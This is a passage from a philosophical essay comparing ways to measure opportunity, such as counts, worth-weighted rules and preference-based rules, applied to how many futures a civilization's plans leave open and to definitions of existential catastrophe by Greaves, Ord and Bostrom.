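4. So every measure misses part of what makes opportunity valuable, and what it misses is the scope for originality.

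Sugden accepts that Carter's physical measure is coherent but describes it as a measure of change from one perspective, in which the world changes to the extent that physical objects move. The measure seems to avoid the second step because it makes no assumptions about what anybody wants, yet Sugden asks, "But why privilege physics?" A biologist or an artist, he says, would see different changes. For example, moving a heap of gravel across a yard displaces far more matter than the death of the last songbird of its species, but a biologist would call the death the larger change, and an artist might be more struck by the silence.

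The claim about originality is stronger than the complaint that people have different perspectives, and it matters more for a civilization. Suppose that three centuries from now, people in plan B's scattered rural communities come to believe that the most important thing about a way of life is how much silence it contains. Today's list does not divide futures by silence, so it has one entry for these communities, whether they are noisy or quiet. A decision that ruled out every quiet version would leave plan B's count at three. Listing quiet and noisy versions separately would fix this, but only after somebody had thought of the distinction.

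This is a particular problem for the insurance argument. People who keep futures open because they expect to learn what is good should also expect to learn new ways of telling futures apart. A list drawn up in advance protects them against ranking the known options wrongly, but much less against overlooking a distinction.

The physical measure does better here than a list of headings. Air moves differently in a quiet history than in a noisy one, so closing off the quiet ones lowers the total. Presumably any difference that people could come to care about will leave some physical trace, and in that sense the measure leaves nothing out. The problem is how it weights those differences. The air in a quiet valley might add only a tiny fraction of what a gravel pit adds to the score, and people who later came to value silence would think the measure had badly underestimated what they stood to lose.

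In later work, Sugden (2010, *Opportunity as mutual advantage*) argues that measures based on the contents of a person's opportunity set miss the open-ended aspects of opportunity that liberals should value. He proposes a conception of opportunity that does not require anyone to specify the set and that treats people as responsible agents rather than rational ones. Someone who applied this conception to a civilization could still ask whether its arrangements leave people room to try things that nobody has thought of. But they could not count the futures that plan A leaves open, so they would need another way to compare it with plan B.

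### Carter's reply and Garnett's rereading

Carter thinks the objection confuses two kinds of neutrality. According to Garnett, Carter replied in 2015 that Sugden shows at most that no metric is value-independent, meaning that nobody can justify one without appealing to values. Carter admits this about the physical measure and recommends the measure because it serves autonomy and progress, values that Mill defended. Carter also maintained that the measure was value-neutral.

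Six years later, Carter made a weaker claim. In the interview with Carter and Costella, he grants that Sugden may well be right that any choice of metric depends on some evaluative perspective. He adds that a metric only has to be value-free to capture the value of freedom as such, and needn't even be very neutral. He finds Sugden's conclusion puzzling because it implies that how much freedom people have matters, but that nobody can ever say how much they have.

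This is a good reply to the question of whether freedom is measurable, but it does little for someone who wants a count that takes no side. The three population scales are all value-free, yet a decision removes most of the range or hardly any of it depending on which scale is used. Carter also allows that the physical measure might need revising if it clashed too badly with common-sense comparisons of freedom. But those comparisons presumably reflect what people normally want to do, so the revised measure would be open to the objection in Sugden's second step.

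Garnett doubts that Sugden made the mistake Carter describes, because Sugden knows there are ethical reasons for valuing opportunity and is unlikely to demand a measure that makes no reference to them. Garnett reads Sugden as arguing that these particular reasons require a measure that cannot exist. Anyone who values opportunity because people may discover or invent new values needs a measure that is neutral in every conceivable dispute about value, including disputes nobody has had yet. But any measure has to count some things and ignore others, which favours some outlooks.

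On this reading, Sugden and Carter disagree about less than they first seem to. Carter claims only that a measure can be neutral relative to a given set of ethical views, and Sugden denies only that a measure can be neutral in every conceivable dispute. They still disagree about whether the value of opportunity requires that much neutrality, and showing that Sugden confused two definitions would not settle this.

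Garnett nevertheless sides with Carter. He argues that any reason for valuing opportunity is a reason for valuing opportunity understood in a particular way. People who want "spaces for individuality" want something fairly definite, and thinking carefully about why they want it should show which notion of opportunity is relevant. Carter claims that the physical notion fits those reasons best. Garnett calls this contestable, but says the argument is now about which metric is best rather than whether there can be one. He concludes that a pure count can be "partially sufficient" for neutrality, as one component of a ranking that also includes variety and worth.

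### Do the reasons select a list?

Garnett's answer is a good reply to the inference from "every measure needs a perspective" to "no measure is possible". It also explains why some lists are silly. A measure that was neutral in every conceivable dispute would have to allow for the view that the most important thing about a planet is how the dust lies on it after everyone is dead. On that view, extinction might close off very few futures. But nobody keeps futures open for the sake of the dust, and their actual reasons (such as that they may be mistaken, or that people learn from each other's experiments) justify ignoring this view.

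Garnett's reasons for being neutral are much less help with lists that sensible people might defend. Two of them, error and autonomy, can lead to different answers on whether federations with different capitals count as different futures. A person who worries mainly about error might say that a federation's capital is very unlikely to be what makes its future good or bad, so the three federations provide hardly more insurance than one. This supports the list of four and puts plan B ahead. A person who cares mainly about autonomy might want to divide futures as the people living in them would. If millions of people think that a world government in Geneva would continue European rule by other means, then for them Nairobi and Geneva are different futures. This supports the list of six and puts plan A ahead.

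Garnett calls a state's action neutral towards a group of citizens, concerning a set of disputes, if the action does not treat them differently on the basis of those disputes. So we should ask which disputes a list of options is neutral about. For example, one person might want a federation and not mind where its capital is, another might accept a federation only if the capital is Nairobi, and a third might want independent cities.

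The list of four treats the first and third people alike, since each has one entry for the future they want. But anyone who uses it has already sided against the second person, whose preferred future has no separate entry. The list of six includes that entry, but it also gives federations three times the weight of independent cities, which the third person can reasonably resent. If the three federations share a single entry's weight, each capital gets 1/3. Losing Nairobi then counts as a third of the loss of the independent cities, and the second person will want to know why. No set of weights can make each federation count as much as the independent cities without making the three together count for more.

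Garnett could reply that a good argument might settle which reasons are strongest. He says much the same about how much weight neutrality deserves against other considerations, which he thinks only substantive philosophical debate can resolve. That seems right, but the debate would be about values, and the resulting list would be neutral only among people who accepted the outcome. There is also some tension with his own case for including a pure count. He wants one partly because judgements of similarity depend on people's practical interests, but dividing the future into options seems to depend on them in the same way, unless the physical measure can be used to divide it.

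Garnett defends the possibility of measuring opportunity but concedes most of what Sugden says about neutrality. How much this concession matters depends on who needs the measure. A liberal state has to be fair to citizens whose disagreements it can find out about, so neutrality over a known range of disputes may be all it needs. A civilization that keeps its options open for people not yet born has to be fair to views that do not yet exist, so Sugden's objection is stronger there.

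### Which level of description fixes the chances?

The lists so far differ only in how they divide a given set of open futures. But which futures are open may also depend on the level at which someone describes the world. Garnett allows that in a few subjects, such as biology, there may be objective reasons to prefer one classification over others. If there were a correct level for describing a civilization's fate, it might determine how finely to divide the futures without any appeal to values.

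The philosopher Hilary Greaves faces this question in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) when trying to define an existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event at least as bad as the premature extinction of humanity. One definition Greaves considers uses objective chances, the chances events really have regardless of what anyone knows. On this definition, a catastrophe occurs between two times if the expected value of the future, calculated from the chances at each time, drops by a large fraction. Anyone using this definition therefore needs an account of where the chances come from.

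Fundamental physics can't rank a civilization's plans by how many futures they leave open. If the basic laws are deterministic, the actual future has a chance of 1 at all times, so every plan that a civilization will in fact adopt leaves exactly one future open, and all such plans tie. If the laws leave room for chance, perhaps no future ever becomes strictly impossible. Greaves points out that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity down to the last atom. In that case every plan leaves every future open, and the plans tie again.

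Ignoring futures that are possible only in this far-fetched sense would again raise the question of where the probabilities come from. As Greaves notes, the line between a live possibility and a bare one has to depend on how probable they are.

Chances seem to appear in less fundamental descriptions. A fair coin has a one in two chance of landing heads, and saying so is useful even if physics is deterministic. Greaves suggests that the best theories of politics might similarly make sense of President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". But there are many such descriptions. Chemistry, biology, psychology, the social sciences and everyday talk about physical objects are all less fundamental than particle physics, and the chances may differ from one to another.

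One of Greaves's examples shows how much the choice of description could matter to a count. A totalitarian government takes over the world, and a resistance movement forms. Advanced AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Under a political description that mentioned only the rulers, the army and the resistance, a revolt might have a fair chance of success, so several futures would be open. If the description also included the technology, only one future would remain. Greaves thinks the true large-scale description would include it. That is plausible here because the other description leaves out a relevant fact. It is harder to say which description is the true one when an economist and a historian both know all the facts but divide them up differently.

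Greaves sees three ways the question might be resolved. One level of description may be special for this purpose. Alternatively, there may be no special level, and whether something counts as an existential catastrophe may be relative to a level. The third option is to abandon these chances and use evidential probabilities, which reflect how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome. She finds the first two plausible at first sight, though both need more work, and leans towards the third because relativity to levels makes the definition unhelpfully complicated.

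None of these gives an option metric the neutral level of detail it needs. If one level is special, there must be a reason, and the most natural candidate is that people make the decisions they care about at that level. That is the same kind of answer as Garnett's. Making the count relative to a level makes the dependence explicit but doesn't settle which plan leaves more open. If plan A leaves more open when the world is described by its capitals, and plan B does when it is described by its forms of government, the person choosing between them has learned nothing new.

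Evidential probabilities avoid the problem of levels, since evidence can come from physics, economics and history together. But they change what the count measures. In the example of the secret dictatorship, people would keep counting futures that had closed long ago, because their evidence still made those futures seem possible. The grain of the list also still matters, because if the count uses a probability threshold, splitting a future can remove it from the count. Suppose a future counts as open if its probability is at least 1%. A world federation with a probability of 2.4% is then open. But if the list divides it equally among three possible capitals, each version has a probability of 0.8%, and none is open.

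Greaves's definition doesn't have this problem, because it adds up expected value instead of counting futures. A federation with a probability of 30% and a value of 10 contributes 3 to the total. If we split it into three versions with different capitals, each with a probability of 10% and a value of 10, each contributes 1 and the total is still 3. The total doesn't depend on whether anyone lists the capitals separately, but it does depend on the judgement that all three federations are equally good.

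## The case for weighting options by their worth

If every list of options reflects value judgements, perhaps a metric should openly use judgements about which options are worth having. The simplest way is to weight each option by its worth and add up the weights. Foster defends the general idea by arguing that counting makes sense if nobody can tell good options from bad ones, but that people usually can, so anyone who ignores that information should explain why.

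Carter objects that a metric that weights options by their worth can favour someone who has no choice left. But those who favour weighting can cite two well-known examples.

### Traffic lights and terrible choices

The first argument comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor's essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), which compares Britain with communist Albania. Albania had banned religion, which Britain allowed, but it had far fewer traffic lights than London. Only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public, mostly once a week, while nearly everyone there had to stop at red lights every day. If we count the acts that each country restricts, Albania might therefore seem freer. Taylor thinks this is absurd, and concludes that people's freedom depends on the importance of what they can do.

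Someone who favours counting can dispute the arithmetic. A red light delays a driver by a minute, but a permanent ban on worship rules out every combination of actions that includes going to church. Carter's measure, which counts combinations, might well rank London as freer. But Taylor's judgement doesn't seem to depend on this calculation. If someone proved that ten thousand extra traffic lights would rule out as many combinations as the ban, hardly anyone would conclude that the two losses were equally serious.

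The second example comes from the economist Amartya Sen's *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990). In Foster's version, one person can choose among three alternatives that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another among three that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal". The plain count gives both a score of 3. Sen finds it odd to say that the second person is as free as the first.

Neither example refutes Carter, who can say that the Albanians and the person with the dismal alternatives have less valuable freedom rather than less freedom. The examples are a much stronger objection to using a plain count to choose between plans, because a civilization left with three dismal futures has lost something that a score of 3 does not measure.

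In 1991, Sen proposed a rule that uses both number and worth. Under this rule, set P offers at least as much as set Q if we can pair each option in Q with a different option in P that is at least as good. This puts the three wonderful alternatives above the three dismal ones. Foster reports that with five options in a strict order of worth, the rule leaves about 15% of pairs of sets unranked, while set inclusion leaves about 61%.

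But some of the gaps are awkward. Two wonderful alternatives can't be ranked against three dismal ones, because the third dismal alternative has nothing to pair with. In the two-plan example, someone who puts Geneva first, then the cities, the rural communities, Nairobi, Singapore and the dictatorship gets no ranking of the plans either, because plan B has the better second-best future but only plan A has a fourth.

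Any rule that weights options by their worth needs a source for its judgements of worth. If the measurer supplies them, the metric isn't value-free, because its definition contains terms like "better". If they come from people's own preferences, the metric may be value-free, because what someone would choose is a psychological fact, and a metric can use it without endorsing the choice. Most economists who write about freedom of choice use preferences. Their metrics still aren't value-neutral, since anyone who thinks people often want the wrong things will object to letting preferences set the weights.

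### Valuing a set by its best member

The standard rule in economics is the indirect-utility rule. It gives a set of options the value of its best member:

U(P) = max u(x), taken over every option x in P,

where u(x) is how good x is by the chooser's own lights. The reasoning is simple. A person can pick only one option in the end and will pick the best, so the others make no difference to how things turn out.

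Foster proves that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must rank one-option sets by how good their options are. Extra options must never lower a set's rank, and adding the same option to two sets must never strictly reverse their order. The fourth condition, which Foster calls composition, is that if a set P offers at least as much as each of the sets Q and R, it also offers at least as much as Q and R combined.

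The proof relies mainly on composition. Let a be the best option in a set and b any other. By the first condition, {a} offers at least as much as {b}, and it also offers at least as much as itself. By composition, {a} offers at least as much as {a, b}. Since extra options never lower a set's rank, {a, b} also offers at least as much as {a}, so the two sets tie. Repeating this with the remaining options shows that every set ties with the set that contains only its best option.

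So each of the other options is worth nothing while the best one is available. Suppose the Geneva federation is the best of the six futures. Plans A and B both leave it open, so they tie with each other and with a plan that leaves open only the Geneva federation. Foster's example is Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. Under the rule, a Jill who can choose among many good careers ranks the same as a Jill who is allowed only to be a civil engineer.

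Anyone who agrees with Berlin that taking away all but one of people's options wrongs them should reject composition. Geneva alone may be as good as Nairobi alone and as good as Singapore alone, but it doesn't follow that having only Geneva is as good as having a choice between Nairobi and Singapore.

The rule also assumes that whoever holds the options will pick the best one. Foster points out that the right score would be different if nature picked at random or a "mortal enemy" chose. Suppose each federation is worth 10, the network of cities 4, the rural communities 2 and the dictatorship 0. The two plans tie at 10 if the civilization picks the best future. If the choice is random, plan A leads 7.5 to about 5.3, and if an enemy chooses, plan B leads 2 to 0. A person choosing a career usually has enough control to justify the assumption. A civilization often doesn't, which is one reason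 to worry about leaving terrible futures open.

### Not knowing what one will want

Other options regain some value if people don't know what they will want when they choose. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who rank sets of options now and will pick one option later. These people never prefer a set to one that contains it, and may prefer two sets combined to either one alone. The indirect-utility rule doesn't allow the second pattern, because the best option in the combined set is also the best option in one of the original sets.

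Kreps showed that people with this pattern behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes, provided that they also meet a consistency condition (if some options add nothing to a set, they add nothing to a larger set that contains it). In its simplest form, the value of a set is the expected value of its best member, as in Arrow's later proposal:

V(P) = Σ p(t) × max u(x, t),

where p(t) is the probability that the person will turn out to have taste t, u(x, t) is how good option x is for someone with that taste, and the maximum is over the options in P.

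Suppose a civilization thinks there is a 60% chance that its descendants will favour world government and a 40% chance that they will favour local independence. The futures have these values:

| Future | If descendants favour world government (60%) | If descendants favour local independence (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three federations | 10 | 3 |
| Network of cities | 4 | 10 |
| Rural communities | 2 | 8 |
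| Dictatorship | 0 | 0 |

The Geneva federation alone scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, and the network of cities alone scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. Together they score 10, because an option rated 10 will be available whichever taste prevails. Plan B therefore scores 10 and plan A only 7.2, the same as Geneva alone.

If options are weighted by their worth instead of counted, the civilization doesn't have to decide how finely to divide the futures, as long as it knows which differences its descendants might care about. For example, splitting the federation into three futures that differ only in their capital leaves plan A's score unchanged, because copies of the same future can't raise the maximum.

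That is a demanding condition, and the score also depends on how strongly people with different tastes feel. Suppose half of the 60% is the chance that descendants will accept a federation only if it governs from Nairobi. They would value that federation at 10, the other two at 0, and everything else as in the middle column. Plan A still scores 7.2, and plan B falls to 8.2 but stays ahead. If those descendants would feel twice as strongly about everything, all their values double and plan A moves ahead, 10.2 to 9.4. Someone has to decide whether Nairobi's supporters would feel twice as strongly, and I know of no neutral way for people with rival outlooks to settle this.

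Doubling a taste's values has the same effect on the score as doubling its probability, before we rescale the probabilities to add up to one. So nobody can tell from how a person ranks sets whether they think a taste is likely or would be strong.

It is just as hard to tell from a person's rankings whether they value choice for its own sake. Kreps's formula reduces to the plain count when there are six equally likely tastes, each of which gives a value of 1 to a different future and 0 to the rest. A person who counts options because choice matters in itself would rank sets the same way as a person who is unsure which of these six odd tastes they will have.

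But the two people would have different reasons. The one who is hedging would stop caring about the other options once they learned which taste would prevail, because the formula then reduces to the indirect-utility rule. So Kreps's approach captures the insurance argument for keeping futures open, but not Berlin's.

### What a reasonable person might choose

An alternative is to count only the options that a reasonable person might choose. Jones and Sugden (1982) took this approach in *Evaluating choice*. The chooser's actual preferences don't matter. Someone who would never become a farmer still has more choice if farming is available, because a reasonable person might choose it.

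The difficulty is deciding what is reasonable. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, reviews the main answers. Some rely on an objective account of what is reasonable to want. Others use the preferences the person might have in future, those of the person's social group, or those held by a large enough share of society. Costella reports that none of these definitions is generally accepted.

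The philosopher Constanze Binder tried to avoid the dispute by deriving reasonable preferences from the person's own values. Suppose Bob is a parent and a doctor. If his values as a parent and as a doctor both favour living near a hospital, any preference that is reasonable for Bob must favour it too. Where his values conflict, he can reasonably prefer either option. Costella objects that people may not know how each of their values ranks every option, and that an outsider would find this even harder to discover.

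For a civilization, the answer can decide which plan wins. Here, a future counts if at least one reasonable kind of person would put it first, or joint first, among those the plan leaves open. If only the two kinds of people in the table above are reasonable, plan A scores 3, because supporters of local independence would also pick a federation over a dictatorship. Plan B scores 2, because nobody would pick the rural communities while the cities were available. If loving village life above everything else is also reasonable, plan B ties with plan A at 3. If admiring dictators is reasonable too, plan A leads again with 4. And if the three federations count as one future, plan A starts with 1 instead of 3, so the problem of grain also returns.

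In *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire*, Sugden (2006) writes that Sen ties people's well-being to their freedom to choose what they have reason to desire, and looks to democratic politics for a collective judgement of what that is. Sugden sides with Mill, who thinks that people should be free to act on whatever desires they have, within a fair distribution of resources, and sees no need for a collective judgement about what is ultimately valuable.

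Voting is a reasonable way for citizens to decide which schools or hospitals to provide, because it gives everyone a say. It works less well for counting a civilization's futures, because the people with the most at stake haven't been born. If today's voters decide that no reasonable person would want to live in scattered villages, the count won't fall when that future becomes impossible, even if later generations would have wanted it.

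### Changing the wants instead of the options

Metrics that depend on what people want have another problem. Berlin pointed out that if freedom were a matter of satisfying desires, people could become freer by getting rid of the desires they couldn't satisfy. A prisoner who learned to want nothing outside the cell would be free. Some people accept something like this conclusion and regard the Stoic or Buddhist who has given up desire as liberated. Most philosophers of freedom reject it, and Costella quotes Carter's reason: calling this state freedom "risks masking important forms of oppression".

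People may also change their wants without meaning to. In Costella's main example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government closes the medical schools, and Bob comes to prefer farming. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that changes because the favoured option has become unavailable. Suppose we compare Bob's options before and after the closure by counting how many of his favourites each set contains. By his original preferences, the earlier set scores 1 because it includes medicine, and the later set scores 0. By his new preferences, both sets score 1 because both include farming, so the closure appears to have caused him no loss.

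This could matter a great deal for a civilization, because the decision that closes a future can also shape the people who might have wanted it. In the first version of the Kreps example, plan A scores 2.8 points less than plan B because it rules out independent cities. But suppose that children who grow up under plan A rarely hear of independent cities, and only 5% come to favour local independence. If we use their tastes, plan A scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 3 = 9.65, and the gap shrinks to 0.35. A government that controlled the schools for long enough could close off almost any future with little apparent loss in score.

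Using the tastes people had before the change gives the right answer about Bob, but it would tie a civilization's score to the outlook of whichever generation does the measuring. People who keep futures open because they expect to learn what is good can hardly want one generation's outlook to set the score.

Reasonable preferences offer another way out, because Bob's adapted preference presumably doesn't make it unreasonable to want to be a doctor. But then someone has to say what is reasonable. Costella thinks this is unnecessary. On her proposal, we keep a person's actual preferences but use them to ask whether an option gives the person more scope for self-expression, since people express what they care about partly by turning other things down. An option adds to this scope if it meets three conditions:

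- The person can compare it with their favourite.
- The person isn't indifferent between the two.
- It isn't worse than the favourite by the standard of every single thing the person cares about.

The third condition is the one that helps Bob. On most theories of adaptive preferences, people in his position come to give more weight to the things farming does well, without changing their minds about what each career offers. Medicine is still better than farming in some respect Bob cares about, so it still counts. The earlier set therefore has two options that count and the later set has only one, whichever of Bob's preferences we use.

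This ingenious reply also gives sensible results for the two plans. For someone who favours a federation and doesn't mind where its capital is, plan A has only one future that counts, because the other capitals make no difference and the dictatorship is presumably worse in every way. Plan B has three, if the cities and the villages each do something better than a federation would.

However, the reply works only if people keep the concerns they started with. Costella accepts that an oppressive society may shape what people care about, so that an option comes to look worse to them in every respect. For example, a woman in a conservative society might see nothing good about a miniskirt. She treats this as a separate problem that her proposal does not solve. Setting it aside seems reasonable for Bob, who grew up before the ban. But a civilization can replace people's concerns entirely over several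 generations, so the problem Costella sets aside is probably more important here than the one she addresses.

Costella also says that her measure isn't value-neutral, because whether an option adds to self-expression depends on the values of the person who has it.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

Carter also objects that metrics combining an amount of freedom with the worth of particular freedoms would use arbitrary weights. If someone says that fifty traffic lights are as bad as a ban on worship, it is hard to see why they shouldn't have said sixty.

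Garnett replies that people can argue about the weights. At one extreme, someone who thinks the reasons for neutrality are always decisive would refuse to judge any liberty worth more than another. At the other, someone who sees no reason to be neutral would count only the liberties that are really valuable. Most liberals are somewhere in between. They admit that people make mistakes about value, but agree with Kramer that judgements about it are very often correct. How much extra weight to give freedom of religion then depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are, and Garnett thinks philosophers can make progress on that.

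I think this only partly answers the charge of arbitrariness. We can show by argument that a ban on worship is much worse than a traffic light, but it seems unlikely that we can show it is exactly fifty times worse. If one country bans worship and another has fifty-five extra traffic lights, their ranking depends on the exact figure.

People would also have to agree on a formula. Foster considers averaging the number of options in a set with the quality of its best option. Suppose one set has three options and a best quality of 7, and another has four options and a best quality of 5. The first scores 5 and the second 4.5. If both gain an option of quality 8, their order reverses, with the first scoring 6 and the second 6.5. It is hard to imagine a philosophical argument for that result. Ranking sets by number and using quality only to break ties avoids the reversal, but then a single extra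 option, however bad, outweighs any difference in quality.

A well-supported weight can still take a side, but it doesn't have to do so in every dispute. In the table, the supporters of world government and of local independence both value the dictatorship at 0. Giving it no weight is a value judgement, but it is neutral between those two groups. It would stop being neutral only if the dispute included someone who values dictatorship. However, most of the weights people need, such as how much a federation counts relative to a network of cities, concern the matters they disagree about.

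### What people say about choice

Whether people value options they wouldn't choose is partly an empirical question. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants acted as spectators, in a position like a policymaker's, and compared fifteen pairs of menus. In each pair, one menu listed the hospitals open to one person, and the other listed those open to another, identical person. For each pair, participants said which menu gave more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which menu was better overall.

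Sometimes a participant thought that one menu offered more freedom but that the other's best hospital was at least as good. The indirect-utility rule never ranks the freer menu higher in such a case. If the participant still said the freer menu was better overall, Ferreira and colleagues took this as a sign that the participant valued freedom for its own sake. Over 80% of participants did this at least once, and it happened in 48% of the relevant cases. The results were very similar in all ten countries.

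The second figure is more informative than the first, because someone who favoured the freer menu only 30% of the time would still have about an 83% chance of doing so at least once in five independent cases. Still, 48% is a lot for a pattern that should never occur under the standard rule. Ferreira and colleagues report that random answers, mistakes and a preference for flexibility don't account for the main results. The check for a preference for flexibility matters because, as Kreps's formula shows, hedging against a change of taste can look just like valuing choice for its own sake.

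They also compared each participant's answers with 23 rules from the theoretical literature to see which fitted best. On the question about freedom, the great majority answered as if they were counting options. On the question about which menu was better overall, rules based on quality fitted best, though participants varied a good deal. This fits Carter's view that the amount of freedom is distinct from its worth, and suggests that many people would describe Sen's person with three dismal alternatives as badly off rather than unfree. Whether people favour the plain count is less clear, because one of the counting rules ignores options too similar to those already on the menu.

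People may also judge differently when the menu is their own. In a 2020 laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux, participants valued a menu less than the best item on it, perhaps because they feared choosing badly. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the hospital study, mentions another experiment in which more than a quarter of participants preferred to have tempting options removed. So the hospital study is good evidence that people want others to have a choice, but weaker evidence about what they want for themselves.

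The survey can't show that any metric is neutral. In 52% of the relevant cases, participants did not put the freer menu first, and a metric that always rewarded extra options would contradict those judgements. Even unanimous agreement would show only that the metric was neutral among the people surveyed, whose answers can't represent values that nobody holds yet. The survey also supplied the menus, so participants never had to decide what counted as a separate option. Judging that three hospitals offer more freedom than two doesn't settle whether a federation governed from Nairobi and one governed from Geneva count as separate futures.

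## Humanity's potential and the futures nobody wants

One of Plan A's four points comes from a permanent dictatorship, which supporters of world government and of local independence both valued at 0. Without it, the two plans tie at 3. Excluding the dictatorship requires much less judgement than weighting every future by its worth, because somebody only has to decide which futures to count. An obvious reason to exclude some futures is that Sen's terrible alternatives score as highly as wonderful ones. Writers on humanity's long-term future also have to decide which futures to count when they try to say what a catastrophe would destroy.

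### Ord's open futures

In *The precipice*, a book about threats to civilization, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". That potential depends on which futures are still open. In a 2019 talk about the book, Ord said that extinction would leave only one possible future, a world without human flourishing. He said that an unrecoverable collapse would leave a narrow range of meagre futures, and a permanent totalitarian regime would leave a narrow range of terrible ones.

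In each description, few futures remain and those few are bad. The second problem matters far more, as Ord's plan for humanity shows. People would first reduce the risk of catastrophe and keep it low. They would then take as long as they needed to work out which future is best, a period Ord calls the "long reflection", and then bring that future about. If they succeeded, they would presumably close off all the others, and the plain count would fall to 1, just as it would after extinction. Ord regards achieving the best future as the fulfilment of humanity's potential and extinction as its destruction, so that potential can't simply be the number of open futures.

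Ord does not define how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. In a note quoted in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he calls this "a deliberate choice" and mentions two candidates: the value of the best future still open, and the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy.

This vagueness is useful to Ord, who wants people from many moral traditions to agree that extinction and permanent tyranny would be disasters. They can agree on that without sharing a formula. But they can't use the definition to compare plan A with plan B, because neither plan destroys nearly everything.

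### Maheshwari's objection

Maheshwari, who reviewed the book in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, points out that the set of all open futures presumably includes some with genocides, wars and many years of mass suffering. If extinction is bad because it destroys this set, then it is bad partly because it rules out those horrors, which Maheshwari finds an odd claim.

It is a very good objection to the plain count. By that count, if a civilization that had adopted plan A went extinct, a quarter of its loss would be the ability to become a permanent dictatorship. But the objection is much weaker against Ord's two candidates. Ruling out a dictatorship changes neither the value of the best open future nor how well things would go under the best policy, which would avoid dictatorship anyway. The objection works only if every extra future adds to humanity's potential, whatever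 that future is like, and Ord never says that.

Maheshwari suggests two repairs. One is to include only good futures in humanity's potential, however people understand "good". The other is to leave the set of futures unchanged and say that extinction is bad because humanity loses the kind of future in which it fulfils its positive potential.

The first repair adds an evaluative term to the option metric. The second can keep the metric value-free, but a fall in the score is then not in itself a reason for regret, because someone still has to check whether the lost futures were of the right kind. That check requires the same value judgements as the first repair.

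Someone also has to decide how good a future must be to count. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its glaring flaws, might still fall far short of the best humanity could achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a continuation of today's world is worth 1, a common-sense utopia 5 and the best feasible future 100. One plan leaves open ten versions of the common-sense utopia, and another leaves open two futures worth 100 each. If "good" means better than today, the first plan has more good futures, 10 to 2, but if it means at least half as good as the best feasible future, the second has more, 2 to 0.

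### "Desirable" development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", has defined it in two ways, which Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* compares. In 2002, Bostrom wrote of outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A later version refers instead to the destruction of its potential "for desirable future development". Adding "desirable" answers Maheshwari's objection, because people who use the definition don't have to regret losing the possibility of a genocide.

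Greaves treats Bostrom's later definition and Ord's as essentially equivalent. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because it would destroy humanity's potential, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life". "Desirable" is evaluative, so potential in Bostrom's sense is not value-free. The concept can still be fairly neutral as long as nobody specifies what is desirable. A federalist and a supporter of local independence can both fear losing desirable futures, much as two people with opposed politics can both use MacCallum's formula for freedom.

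They can't count those futures together, though. If the federalist wants only federations, plan A has three desirable futures and plan B has one. If the supporter of local independence wants only cities and villages, plan A has none and plan B has two.

The two might find it easier to agree on which futures to leave out, since neither wants the dictatorship. But people can't always agree on this, and their agreement isn't always reassuring. Ord also worries about "desired dystopias". His examples quoted by Convergence Analysis include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and one in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that turn out to be incapable of feeling. The people who brought these worlds about would want them, and would probably have ranked them among the most desirable futures.

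### Three readings of potential

Greaves tries to define potential precisely, and tests the idea on a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch". In this scenario, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. Greaves thinks the takeover would still be an existential catastrophe despite this small chance.

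The following example uses numbers that are not from Greaves. A civilization has two possible futures, each with a probability of 50%. It may flourish, which is worth 100, or fall under a permanent dictatorship, which is worth 0, the same as extinction. The takeover then reduces the chance of flourishing to 1%.

On the first reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that remains possible. Since the civilization could still flourish, its potential is 100 both before and after the takeover. The plain count of possible futures also stays at two. Neither measure reflects the loss, because both depend only on which futures are possible.

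On the second reading, potential is expected value. The takeover reduces it from 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, a loss of 98%. Greaves suggests that a catastrophe might have to destroy 90% of the expected value of humanity's future, or perhaps only 50%, and the takeover exceeds both thresholds.

A count cannot distinguish a disaster from a triumph by using probabilities alone; somebody has to judge which future is better. If the count ignores futures with a probability below 5%, its score falls from 2 to 1 after the takeover. But the score would also fall from 2 to 1 if there were no takeover and a treaty raised the chance of flourishing to 99%. Every rule that uses only the probabilities of the futures must give the takeover and the treaty the same score, because each leaves one future at 99% and the other at 1%.

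On the third reading, potential is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as possible. This is Ord's second candidate. If acting well would be enough to secure the flourishing future, the five measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Before | After the takeover | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Count of futures with a probability of at least 5% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
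| Value of the best possible future | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value | 50 | 1 | 99 |
| Expected value if humanity acts as well as possible | 100 | 100 | 100 |

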